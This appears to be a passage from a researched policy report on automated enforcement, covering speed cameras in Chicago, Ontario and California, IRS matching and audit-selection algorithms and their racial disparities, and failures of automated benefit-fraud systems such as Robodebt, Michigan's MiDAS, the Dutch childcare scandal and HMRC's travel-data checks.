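Sutton and Tilahun found that speed cameras reduced fatal and serious crashes by 15%, based only on data from 2015 to 2017. They also found little relationship between how much a camera improved safety and how many tickets it issued, according to CBS News' *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact*. A camera can therefore fine thousands of people without preventing many crashes. They recommended that the city remove or relocate the cameras that weren't improving safety and lower its fines.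 Officials said they would evaluate those cameras but had no plans to shrink the programme, according to ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*.

### Ontario switches its cameras off

Ontario, Canada's most populous province, banned municipal speed cameras in 2025. It had allowed cities to use them since 2017, and Toronto launched its programme in 2020. Hospital and university researchers credited Toronto's cameras with a 45% reduction in the share of vehicles speeding.

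The province mainly objected to cities using the cameras as a source of revenue (Ontario government, *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras*, 2025). One Toronto camera had issued over 65,000 tickets and collected nearly C$7 million (The Safety Mag, *Municipal speed cameras banned in Ontario*). Transport minister Prabmeet Sarkaria called the cameras a "cash grab" and doubted that they worked, but didn't directly answer a question about the hospital's research (CP24, *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario*, 2025).

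Like Fresno's council, the province left the rule itself in place. The ban took effect on 14 November 2025, and Toronto then measured speeds at 104 former camera sites. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) gives these results, with the speed bands added together here:

| Speed limit | Sites | Over the limit, with cameras | Over the limit, after removal | At least 11km/h over, with cameras | At least 11km/h over, after removal |
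|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30km/h | 13 | 37.5% | 71.1% | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40km/h | 53 | 19.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50km/h or more | 38 | 15.9% | 41.5% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 20.4% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

After the cameras were removed, the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below rose by an average of 4.8km/h. The city had no comparison group, and it took the earlier readings from the cameras and the later ones from three-day speed studies. But when staff compared the two methods at sites where cameras were still running, the readings differed by less than 1km/h overall. The increase is also slightly larger than expected if removing the cameras had only undone the 45% reduction.

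Other Ontario data show a similar pattern. Global News reported that compliance at Ottawa's original camera sites rose from 16% to 87% over four years, and that speeding increased again after the cameras were removed. *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500% after speed camera* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the number of vehicles travelling at 60km/h or more on Parkside Drive was up by over 500% in July 2026. That is a single street, and an unusually contentious one, where vandals had reportedly cut down the camera four times in the months up to April 2025.

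Ticketed drivers in Říčany kept driving more slowly for two years, but they were still passing working cameras. Ontario's experience suggests that much of the compliance disappears once drivers know nobody is checking.

It is too early to say whether the ban has caused more deaths. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, two of them within 100 metres of a former camera site. In the same months of the previous four years, it had between 16 and 25.

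Replacing cameras with people would be expensive. Toronto's traffic police unit costs about C$93 per ticket, and the force said it had no capacity or money for more traffic work. Camera revenue had also covered the C$31.2 million cost of the city's school crossing guards. The province offered municipalities up to C$210 million in one-off funding for speed bumps and other safety measures. These may work better than fines on some streets, because they slow drivers down before anyone breaks the limit. But when the bill passed, Sarkaria said that speed bumps and roundabouts would not be ready before the cameras were removed, though larger signs would be up.

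### The American backlash and California's design

Speed cameras are spreading in the United States while losing federal support. More than two dozen states allow them, including recent additions Florida, California, Hawaii, Michigan and Minnesota. But in July 2026, the Federal Highway Administration removed them from its list of "Proven Safety Countermeasures", according to WNYC's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash*. It also dropped bike lanes and other speed-related measures. The agency said it was aligning its safety recommendations with the Trump administration's priorities, a political reason that doesn't weaken the findings from New York or England.

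Drivers often have specific objections to camera tickets. Carlos Acosta, who worked in the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office for 27 years, got two near his home in the middle of the day, when the children were inside the school. Florida's cameras run throughout the school day and ticket anyone driving more than 10mph over the limit in force at the time. In Georgia, people complained that warning lights weren't flashing or that they hadn't known they were in a school zone.

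More than 100 of the 180 members of Georgia's House of Representatives signed on to a camera ban in 2025, but legislative leaders seemed to prefer better signs and shorter hours. Decatur already limits its cameras to short periods around the start and end of the school day. They still produced 4,500 valid citations in January 2025, so enforcement can remain substantial with shorter hours.

California's speed camera programme limits both the size of fines and how the money from them can be spent. In Los Angeles, only cars going at least 11mph over the limit trigger the cameras. Fines start at $50 and rise to $100 at 16mph over, $200 at 26mph over and $500 for driving at more than 100mph, according to Feder (2026), in *LA Just Powered Up Speed Cameras*. For the first 60 days, speeding drivers get only warnings. The city has to spend any money it raises on safety improvements to the streets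 where drivers were ticketed.

The low starting fine is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's result that fines should be smaller when detection is better, and drivers in Říčany responded strongly to a ticket of about $40. A smaller fine also hurts poor households less, although a flat $50 fine is still a larger share of a low income than of a high one.

Earmarking the money may do less to protect the programme from critics. Toronto spent camera revenue on crossing guards and traffic officers, and the province still banned the cameras, calling them a money-making scheme. Earmarking can also make street safety budgets depend on fines, which fall as drivers slow down. California's rule at least directs the money towards changes that could eventually make a camera unnecessary.

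San Francisco switched on California's first speed cameras in 2025, and early data showed a 72% reduction in speeding, according to the Los Angeles transport department. Los Angeles turned on the first 25 of its planned 125 cameras in late October 2026, and its first fines are due in late December. The city must report to the state legislature on the programme's safety and economic effects after five years.

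## Whose taxes are checked when computers do the checking?

Unlike a speed camera, which has to photograph the car itself, a tax agency can check most people's income because someone else, such as an employer or a bank, has already reported it. This is called third-party reporting. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, received almost 4.6 billion of these reports in the fiscal year ending September 2024 (IRS, 2025).

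### How matching works

After each year ends, American employers send the IRS a form for each worker showing what they paid and how much tax they withheld. Banks, brokers and business clients send similar forms for interest, investments and freelance work. Each form carries a taxpayer number, so the IRS knows whose income it is. When that person's tax return arrives, a computer compares it with the forms. If a bank reported $900 of interest and the return shows none, the IRS can send a computer-generated notice proposing extra tax. The taxpayer can agree and pay, or send evidence that the bank made a mistake or that the money appears elsewhere on the return. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS can eventually add the tax to the bill. In practice, the taxpayer has to disprove the bank's figure.

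The IRS closed 987,460 of these matching cases in fiscal year 2025 and assessed $5.9 billion in extra tax, according to its *Compliance presence*. It closed about half as many audits, 497,621, but auditors recommended $26.8 billion in extra tax. That is about $6,000 per matching case and $54,000 per audit, though taxpayers can still appeal the auditors' recommendations. In another 592,773 cases, the IRS used third-party reports to work out the tax owed by people who had not filed a return.

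Most of the cost of matching is fixed, and an extra notice costs little unless the taxpayer disputes it. An audit takes an examiner's time from the start. Even auditing a typical low-income tax credit claim takes about five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, and audits of high earners are far more complex.

The audit rate is a poor guide to how closely the IRS checks employees. The IRS audited only 0.3% of individual returns for 2018, but it can compare almost every salary with an employer's report. For someone who runs a cash business, the small chance of an audit may be the only check.

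### People report what the tax office can already see

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested how much this difference matters in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 tax filers. The auditors found that people had hidden well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but around 40% of the income they had to report themselves. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

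The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

American estimates show a similar pattern. The IRS projected a gross tax gap, meaning tax owed but not paid on time, of $696 billion for 2022. It estimates that people fail to report about 1% of wages and similar income, which employers report to the IRS and withhold tax from. They fail to report about 6% of income with substantial reporting but no withholding, and 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as many small-business takings. The difference between 1% and 6% suggests that withholding also improves compliance. Self-employed people may also be more or less willing to cheat than employees, so these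 comparisons can't show exactly how much evasion a new reporting rule would prevent.

A government can sometimes make an old rule enforceable by finding a new source of data. French homeowners have to declare a swimming pool because it raises the value on which they pay property tax, but many never did. In 2021, the French tax authority began a trial in nine départements, using software from Capgemini and Google that looks for pools in aerial photographs and compares them with property records. By August 2022, the trial had uncovered 20,356 undeclared pools and raised about €10 million, or nearly €500 a pool. According to press reports that spring, the software had an error rate of about 30%, partly because it mistook solar panels for pools. If the authority had billed owners automatically at that error rate, it would have sent thousands of wrong bills.

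France used aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools, which it could tax under existing law. Pools are unusually easy to find because they stay in one place and have a distinctive shape, but aerial photographs can't show that a builder takes half his payments in cash.

Matching can also go badly wrong when officials use data for a purpose it doesn't suit, as Australia's welfare agency did with tax records in its Robodebt scheme.

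### Who gets audited

The IRS can settle many of the obvious cases using third-party reports, so it uses audits for claims it can't easily match to those reports. These include claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and can pay them more than they owe in tax. The IRS usually knows what a claimant's employer paid, but it's harder to establish whether a child lived with the claimant for more than half the year, which the rules also require.

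Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so they used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. Weighting each return by that probability tends to understate the gap, while fitting a line between the probability and the audit rate tends to overstate it. They confirmed both tendencies using North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race.

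By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else. The true ratio between the two rates lies between 2.9 and 4.7. The gap exists partly because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. But the IRS also audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. This difference among claimants accounts for 70% to 73% of the whole gap in the study's main breakdown, and for 32% to 83% in other breakdowns.

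Audits by mail account for nearly all of the gap, 0.80 of the 0.81 percentage points in the lower estimate. The IRS chose Black and non-Black taxpayers for in-person audits at similar rates. Mail audits are cheap because an examiner asks for proof on only one or two points and can refuse the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. For most EITC returns, an audit cost the IRS $23.09 in staff time, compared with $369.70 for returns with substantial business income.

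The burden on the claimant can be much larger. About two-thirds of these audits happen before the IRS pays the refund, so a family may wait months for money it needs for rent. Some eligible people don't reply because they can't understand the letter or find the documents. The IRS then records a successful audit, even though it may have taken a credit from someone entitled to it.

The IRS did have a reason to check these claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* reports that the agency estimated 42% to 49% of EITC returns from 2006 to 2008 contained an incorrect claim. An advisory subcommittee also concluded, in the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), that outside political pressure to crack down on overpayments influenced how IRS staff set the audit algorithms.

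### Which mistake should the computer look for?

A program can rank tax returns by how likely they are to contain any error or by how much tax is probably missing. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared these two approaches using about 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Random audits matter because ordinary ones provide no data on people the IRS never suspected.

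One model predicted whether a taxpayer had underpaid by at least $200, and another predicted the amount. Each selected the same number of people for audit, about 1.1 million when scaled up to the whole country. Only 3.5% of the first model's audits turned up nothing substantial, but it selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, and its audits found only $3.05 billion. The second model moved audits towards people with high incomes, and its audits found $10.22 billion.

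The second model also led to many more audits that found no substantial error, about 262,000 (23.3% of its total) compared with 39,000 for the first. It cost $500 million to run rather than $80 million. It brought in over $6 billion more after costs, but found only about $20 for every dollar of auditors' time, while the first model found almost $40. An agency with a tight budget, or one that judges itself by its return on each dollar, will tend to audit poorer people. When Black and colleagues chose audits purely for that return, nearly all the audits fell on low earners.

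The racial gap depended mainly on which dollars the IRS counted. Elzayn and colleagues found that the choice between "any error" and "dollars owed" did not substantially drive it. The IRS designed its main program for choosing EITC audits to find wrongly claimed credits. A taxpayer who hides a large business income may also claim a credit wrongly, but the credit is only a small part of the missing tax.

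The researchers simulated different targets while keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at 1.45%. The simulations with perfect knowledge rank people by what a full audit found, which no agency could know in advance.

| How the simulation chose EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
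| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted unpaid tax of every kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Perfect knowledge of unpaid tax of every kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The actual rates in 2014 were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, close to the first row. Black claimants were more likely to have claimed a child who didn't qualify, while the people who concealed the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Which group the computer selected more often therefore depended on the target, even though the computer wasn't given taxpayers' race.

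Prediction errors probably widened the gap. Selecting returns by predicted credit overclaims produced a larger racial gap than selecting them by actual overclaims. One likely reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships more often lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns. A valid claim by a father whose name is missing may therefore look false.

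Changing what the model predicts would change the kind of audits the IRS does, as well as who is audited. If the model predicted all unpaid tax, 93% of the selected returns would have substantial business income, compared with 3% if it predicted credit overclaims. Examination costs would rise nearly tenfold for the same number of audits. The extra tax found would more than cover the increase, but the IRS would first need the examiners to do the work.

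### What the IRS changed

Danny Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, wrote to Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings on race. He promised far fewer postal audits of credit claims and said the agency had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

Audits of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claims did fall, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a review by the tax agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107 over the same period, so its total barely changed. The division was not shifting its audits to the rich, since nearly all those it had planned for 2024 were of people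 with incomes below $400,000.

The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and began testing two machine-learning alternatives. One predicts which claimants are ineligible for credits, and the other looks for false business expenses on returns that claim them. The second is closer to what the research recommended. But when TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results to publish and had set no goal for how much the racial gap should shrink. Cutting EITC audits should reduce the overall gap whichever model the IRS uses, so a smaller gap wouldn't show that the new models treat claimants more evenly.

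### How old audits steer new ones

Agencies also use data from audits to choose later ones. An agency that mostly checks credit claims will learn much more about mistakes in those claims than about hidden business income.

Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model this problem mathematically. Suppose a tax office is watching for a loophole that sometimes becomes available and later closes. The office can't observe this directly, so it holds a belief, p, about the probability that the loophole is open. Catching somebody proves that it is, and p jumps to 1. Between catches, the belief changes at this rate:

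ṗ = ρ_L(1 − p) − ρ_H p − p(1 − p)λxy

The first two terms describe loopholes opening (at rate ρ_L) and closing (at rate ρ_H) on their own. The last term describes what the office learns from checking and finding nothing. It depends on how often opportunities arise (λ), how often people take them (x) and how intensively the office checks (y). If y is zero, the last term disappears because the office learns nothing, and its belief drifts towards the long-run average.

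A short-sighted office checks only when the expected harm exceeds the cost of checking. If an open loophole loses $100,000 a month and monitoring it costs $20,000, the office stops once p, its estimate of the probability that the loophole is open, falls below 20%. If the long-run average is also below 20%, the office never starts again, however many people later use the loophole. If the average is above 20%, the estimate rises until checking is just worth its cost. In both cases, the office does no better in the long run than if it had ignored its data and relied on the average.

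The best policy in the model is to keep doing some checks even when they don't seem worthwhile, because they may reveal that conditions have changed. These extra checks also deter people, who know that the office wants the information. But this advantage disappears if potential offenders can see the same data and work out when the office will check less. This supports keeping audit rules confidential, as the IRS does, though secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to discover a racial gap.

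Che and colleagues mention New York City's search for illegally divided homes. Inspectors ordered people to leave 13% of the buildings they visited before they used predictive data, and more than 70% afterwards. The higher rate means they wasted fewer visits, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous buildings the program missed, because inspectors never visited those. An earlier version of the work, *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024), warns that the same process can lead to over-policing in neighbourhoods that already had a reputation for crime.

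The model is theoretical and assumes that the enforcer learns only from its own checks. Tax agencies also receive third-party reports whether or not they conduct audits, so the problem should be most serious for income that nobody else reports. Random audits are the obvious remedy. The IRS conducted roughly 13,500 to 15,500 a year between 2010 and 2014, and without them neither study of audit selection could have measured what ordinary audits missed. But even random audits can miss sophisticated evasion by people with very high incomes.

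### Fewer auditors and more software

The IRS has lost many of the people who follow up on what its computers find. Its workforce fell from about 102,000 to 74,000 during 2025, according to the tax software company IRS Solutions, citing the agency's National Taxpayer Advocate. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reported in 2026 that one in four enforcement workers had left, and the administration has asked for a further 18% cut to enforcement in fiscal year 2027.

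Enforcement revenue has held up better than staffing so far. It fell about 5%, from a record $98.7 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $93.8 billion in 2025, according to Taxgirl (2026). Audits can take years, and some of the money came from work that began before the cuts, so these figures don't show that software has replaced the missing staff. The number of open investigations into unfiled returns also rose from 2.05 million to 3.23 million during fiscal year 2025, which is a sign of a backlog.

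IRS leaders say they will conduct fewer audits but use AI to choose them better. The agency already used AI in 2023 to help pick 75 of the country's largest partnerships for examination. Partnerships are hard to audit because they pass their profits on to partners, who may themselves be other partnerships, so an examiner may have to follow the money through several layers. Software can identify a partnership that looks suspicious, but people will still do most of the work of proving what it owes unless AI agents become reliable at reading partnership records.

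Partnership audits are expected to fall from 3,174 in fiscal year 2025 to 2,932 in 2026, based on figures from Kiplinger. Audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more are expected to fall from 6,786 to 2,264. Kiplinger presents the 2026 numbers as final, but it published them before the fiscal year ended, so they must be forecasts or partial counts.

The IRS still examines large companies closely. A relatively small number of corporate audits produced nearly half of the extra tax its examiners recommended in fiscal year 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026). In 2024 the agency planned to sharply raise its audit rate for companies with more than $250 million in assets, to 22.6% by 2026 (Fortune, 2024), but Congress has since taken back most of the money for the wider enforcement effort.

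Kiplinger expects the IRS to rely more on matching notices and on mail audits of refundable credits, including the EITC, because both are cheap. If it does, better software and fewer examiners could return the agency to the audit pattern it began to change in 2023.

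## What happened when benefit agencies automated fraud detection?

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, had been comparing claimants' declared earnings with tax office records since 2004. The comparisons revealed about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department investigated only the riskiest 20,000 or so because each investigation took staff time, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). An officer would check the file, contact the claimant and, if that didn't explain the difference, require the employer to provide detailed pay records.

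In 2015 the government approved a plan, later known as Robodebt, to pursue far more of these discrepancies. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as before. It would save labour by sending letters automatically, having claimants enter their own pay details on a website, and no longer asking employers for records.

The department had been able to detect possible debts cheaply for more than a decade before Robodebt. Under Robodebt, proving them became cheap too, because the department began to accept much weaker evidence that somebody owed it money.

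### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian unemployment benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Tax records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a financial year. If a claimant didn't explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure equally between the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

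Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$20,800 in total, and claims no benefits during that time. She then has no work for the next 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit for a single person, which was A$538.80 a fortnight according to YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017). She is entitled to all of the A$7,004.40 she receives.

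Under the same rates, a claimant could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each extra dollar up to A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. If the employer reports only the total for the financial year, averaging gives this result:

Assumed income: $20,800 ÷ 26 = $800 a fortnight

Assumed overpayment: 0.5 × ($254 − $104) + 0.6 × ($800 − $254) = $402.60 a fortnight

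False debt: 13 × $402.60 = $5,233.80

A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$5,757.18, which is most of the benefit she received. She told the truth throughout, but the system flags her because her employer reported A$20,800 and she declared none of it to Centrelink. She earned that money while she wasn't claiming, so she had no reason to report it.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, and the Ombudsman found that it sometimes worked in a claimant's favour. But it works badly for people with irregular work, who often claim unemployment benefit. It also works badly for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

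### Why so few people corrected the figure

Claimants could avoid averaging by entering their pay for each fortnight, if they still had the records. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about work from up to five years earlier. Some employers had since closed. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. These details come from the overview of a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

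Only about 40% of people made contact during pilots in 2015, so the department could have predicted that most would have their incomes averaged. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. Some had moved house and never received the letter. Others logged on and confirmed that the annual figure was right, without knowing that the system would then spread it across the year.

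Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the department to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues helping to prepare that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised the plan's development as minister and later became prime minister.

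The Ombudsman's 2017 report concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. But the department had less information than before because it had stopped asking employers for it.

Appeals did little to correct the system. An administrative tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts, ruling that an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level of appeal, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them.

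The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, two months after its most senior legal adviser told it that averages couldn't establish a debt. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### What Robodebt cost

The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Instead it unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the outstanding debts.

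On top of the refunds, a class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid a Robodebt they didn't owe can take A$1,750 without evidence of harm, or claim a larger sum if they can document their losses. Relatives can claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to someone's death. The court expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

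Some claimants had been overpaid. The settlement has a separate category for people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the amount the government had taken from them. The government had no lawful basis to claim the A$1.763 billion in debts, but claimants may still have owed some of that money.

### Michigan automates the verdict

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further by letting a computer decide who had committed fraud. The agency had reason to want better enforcement. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 after the recession, and auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

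Michigan's new system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases in October 2013 and also searched up to six years of earlier claims. The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had followed automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). The fine could be four times the overpayment, so someone overpaid by $1,000 could owe $5,000 in total.

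A mismatch between two records can't by itself show an intention to deceive, which fraud normally involves. A claimant may have misunderstood a question, or an employer may have entered the wrong date. A caseworker could have asked about this before accusing anyone. Michigan removed staff from the decision about whether fraud had occurred, whereas Australia mainly removed them from gathering proof.

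Michigan acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings no human had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A later, broader review reversed 85% of 62,784 fraud accusations against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The two rates cover different sets of cases, and both measure false accusations of fraud, so some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid by mistake.

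The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds before many of them could contest the finding. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and when lawyers challenged the accusations, the state couldn't produce evidence for them, according to Carr. The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017. A further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people received final approval in January 2024, after they had waited almost nine years. It averaged less than $7,000 per person before legal fees.

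### The Dutch model and the repayment rule

The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims its staff should examine. The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and its scores changed as it learned from past cases, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). A civil servant then had to review each flagged claim without being told why its score was high, so the review was not a useful check.

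Officials used an "all or nothing" rule, not the model, to determine how much a parent had to repay. A parent who couldn't account for part of the year's childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't show that she had paid €500 of her own contribution might owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this approach until October 2019.

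The repayment rule probably explains most of the financial ruin, and the model helps to explain who suffered it. If the authority had chosen parents at random but still reclaimed the whole benefit over a small gap in their records, other families would have faced ruinous debts instead. Reclaiming only the unproven part would have made such debts much smaller, although non-Dutch parents would still have faced more investigations under the model.

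An exact split is impossible because some of the targeting didn't need a model. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* argues that reforming algorithms won't be enough while politicians keep treating poor people and immigrants as suspects. The Dutch case supports that argument, because officials and judges applied the harshest part of the policy themselves.

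Families lost their homes, and some couples divorced under the strain. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### Who does the checking

In all three countries, the agency avoided the work of checking carefully and left it to people with little money or time. This can look efficient in an agency's accounts even when it wastes time overall. If an officer could settle a case in two hours and a claimant needs ten, handing the job to the claimant saves the agency two hours but adds eight hours to the total.

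Claimants may also be unable to get records from a former employer. Australian officials had legal powers to demand them, but a former waiter whose old boss won't answer the phone has no such power.

An agency may wrongly treat a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. Some Australians paid debts they didn't owe because they couldn't prove otherwise, and their payments would have counted towards the scheme's savings. The US tax agency has a similar problem when it audits low-income workers by post and counts an unanswered audit as a success.

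The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to get automated decisions reviewed, and that the rules and algorithms be published so independent experts could examine them. It also proposed restoring a six-year limit on debt recovery, which would stop the government from demanding proof of what someone earned decades ago.

Before automation, Australia's department already asked claimants for their pay records, but an officer could ask the employer if a claimant had none. Keeping that fallback in the automated system would have made it slower and more expensive, but would also have prevented many of the false debts.

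### Amsterdam's careful pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that helped the city decide which new applications for social assistance to investigate further. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 pieces of information about each application, and an employee checked the cases it flagged. Because the city screened applications before paying anyone, a mistaken flag led to an unnecessary investigation rather than a sudden demand to repay years of benefits.

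Amsterdam found bias in its model during testing, revised the model, and then ran a live pilot from April to August 2023. The model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site. This is some evidence that automation can reduce wrongful investigations, though it comes from the city's own summary of a five-month trial.

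Amsterdam's summary says that the analysis of bias was inconclusive, while the Pulitzer Center, which supported an investigation of the project by three news organisations, says that some biases remained, including one against women. The city abandoned the model.

Smart Check's failure is less damning than Robodebt's because the city tested it on a limited scale, looked for unfair results and stopped when it couldn't rule them out. But the project shows that making fewer mistakes overall doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are fairly distributed. A city could reasonably prefer a less accurate method if the more accurate one repeatedly singles out women, and also ask whether its caseworkers do the same.

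### Britain stops child benefit using travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. It estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. Much of this happens because people don't report changes, such as moving abroad. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday.

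In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot that compared claims with Home Office travel records to find people who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed 12% of the matches, mostly people who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC then stopped the remaining claimants' payments and asked them for proof of residence.

HMRC judged 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit investigations, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). On those figures, 39 of every 100 families investigated were eligible, instead of the usual 50. That is an improvement, but HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some of the 61% may have been eligible.

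HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, so it brought in temporary workers. Managers thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. They made this change at a workshop, without formally assessing the risks.

People travelling to most European countries also received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The pilot had used a six-page letter.

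The travel data included passengers who had booked a flight and then cancelled, and it missed the return journeys of people who flew abroad and came home by ferry or train. Families in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and appear never to have come back. Simon Pilbrow, from near London, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow. Two years later HMRC told him it had no record of his return and stopped his benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

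| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Payroll check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Period of travel searched | 12 months | 5 years |
| Matches confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Matches confirmed eligible or cleared by payroll check | 46% | 59% |

The pilot's figure is 54% in this table, not 61%, because the table includes the matches that staff removed before opening an enquiry. HMRC attributes the lower rate in the rollout to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone. That may explain part of the difference, but HMRC still stopped payments to about 14,000 families it later accepted as eligible.

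HMRC told auditors that staff, not software, had made every decision to suspend a payment. Having staff decide offered little protection when they hadn't checked whether the claimant had a job in Britain.

After complaints and press reports in October 2025, HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check and automatically restored 5,327 payments, fewer than four in ten of those owed to eligible families. Even if staff had done the same check at the start, more than 8,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments while HMRC made enquiries. Stopping payments before hearing from claimants therefore did more damage than dropping the payroll check.

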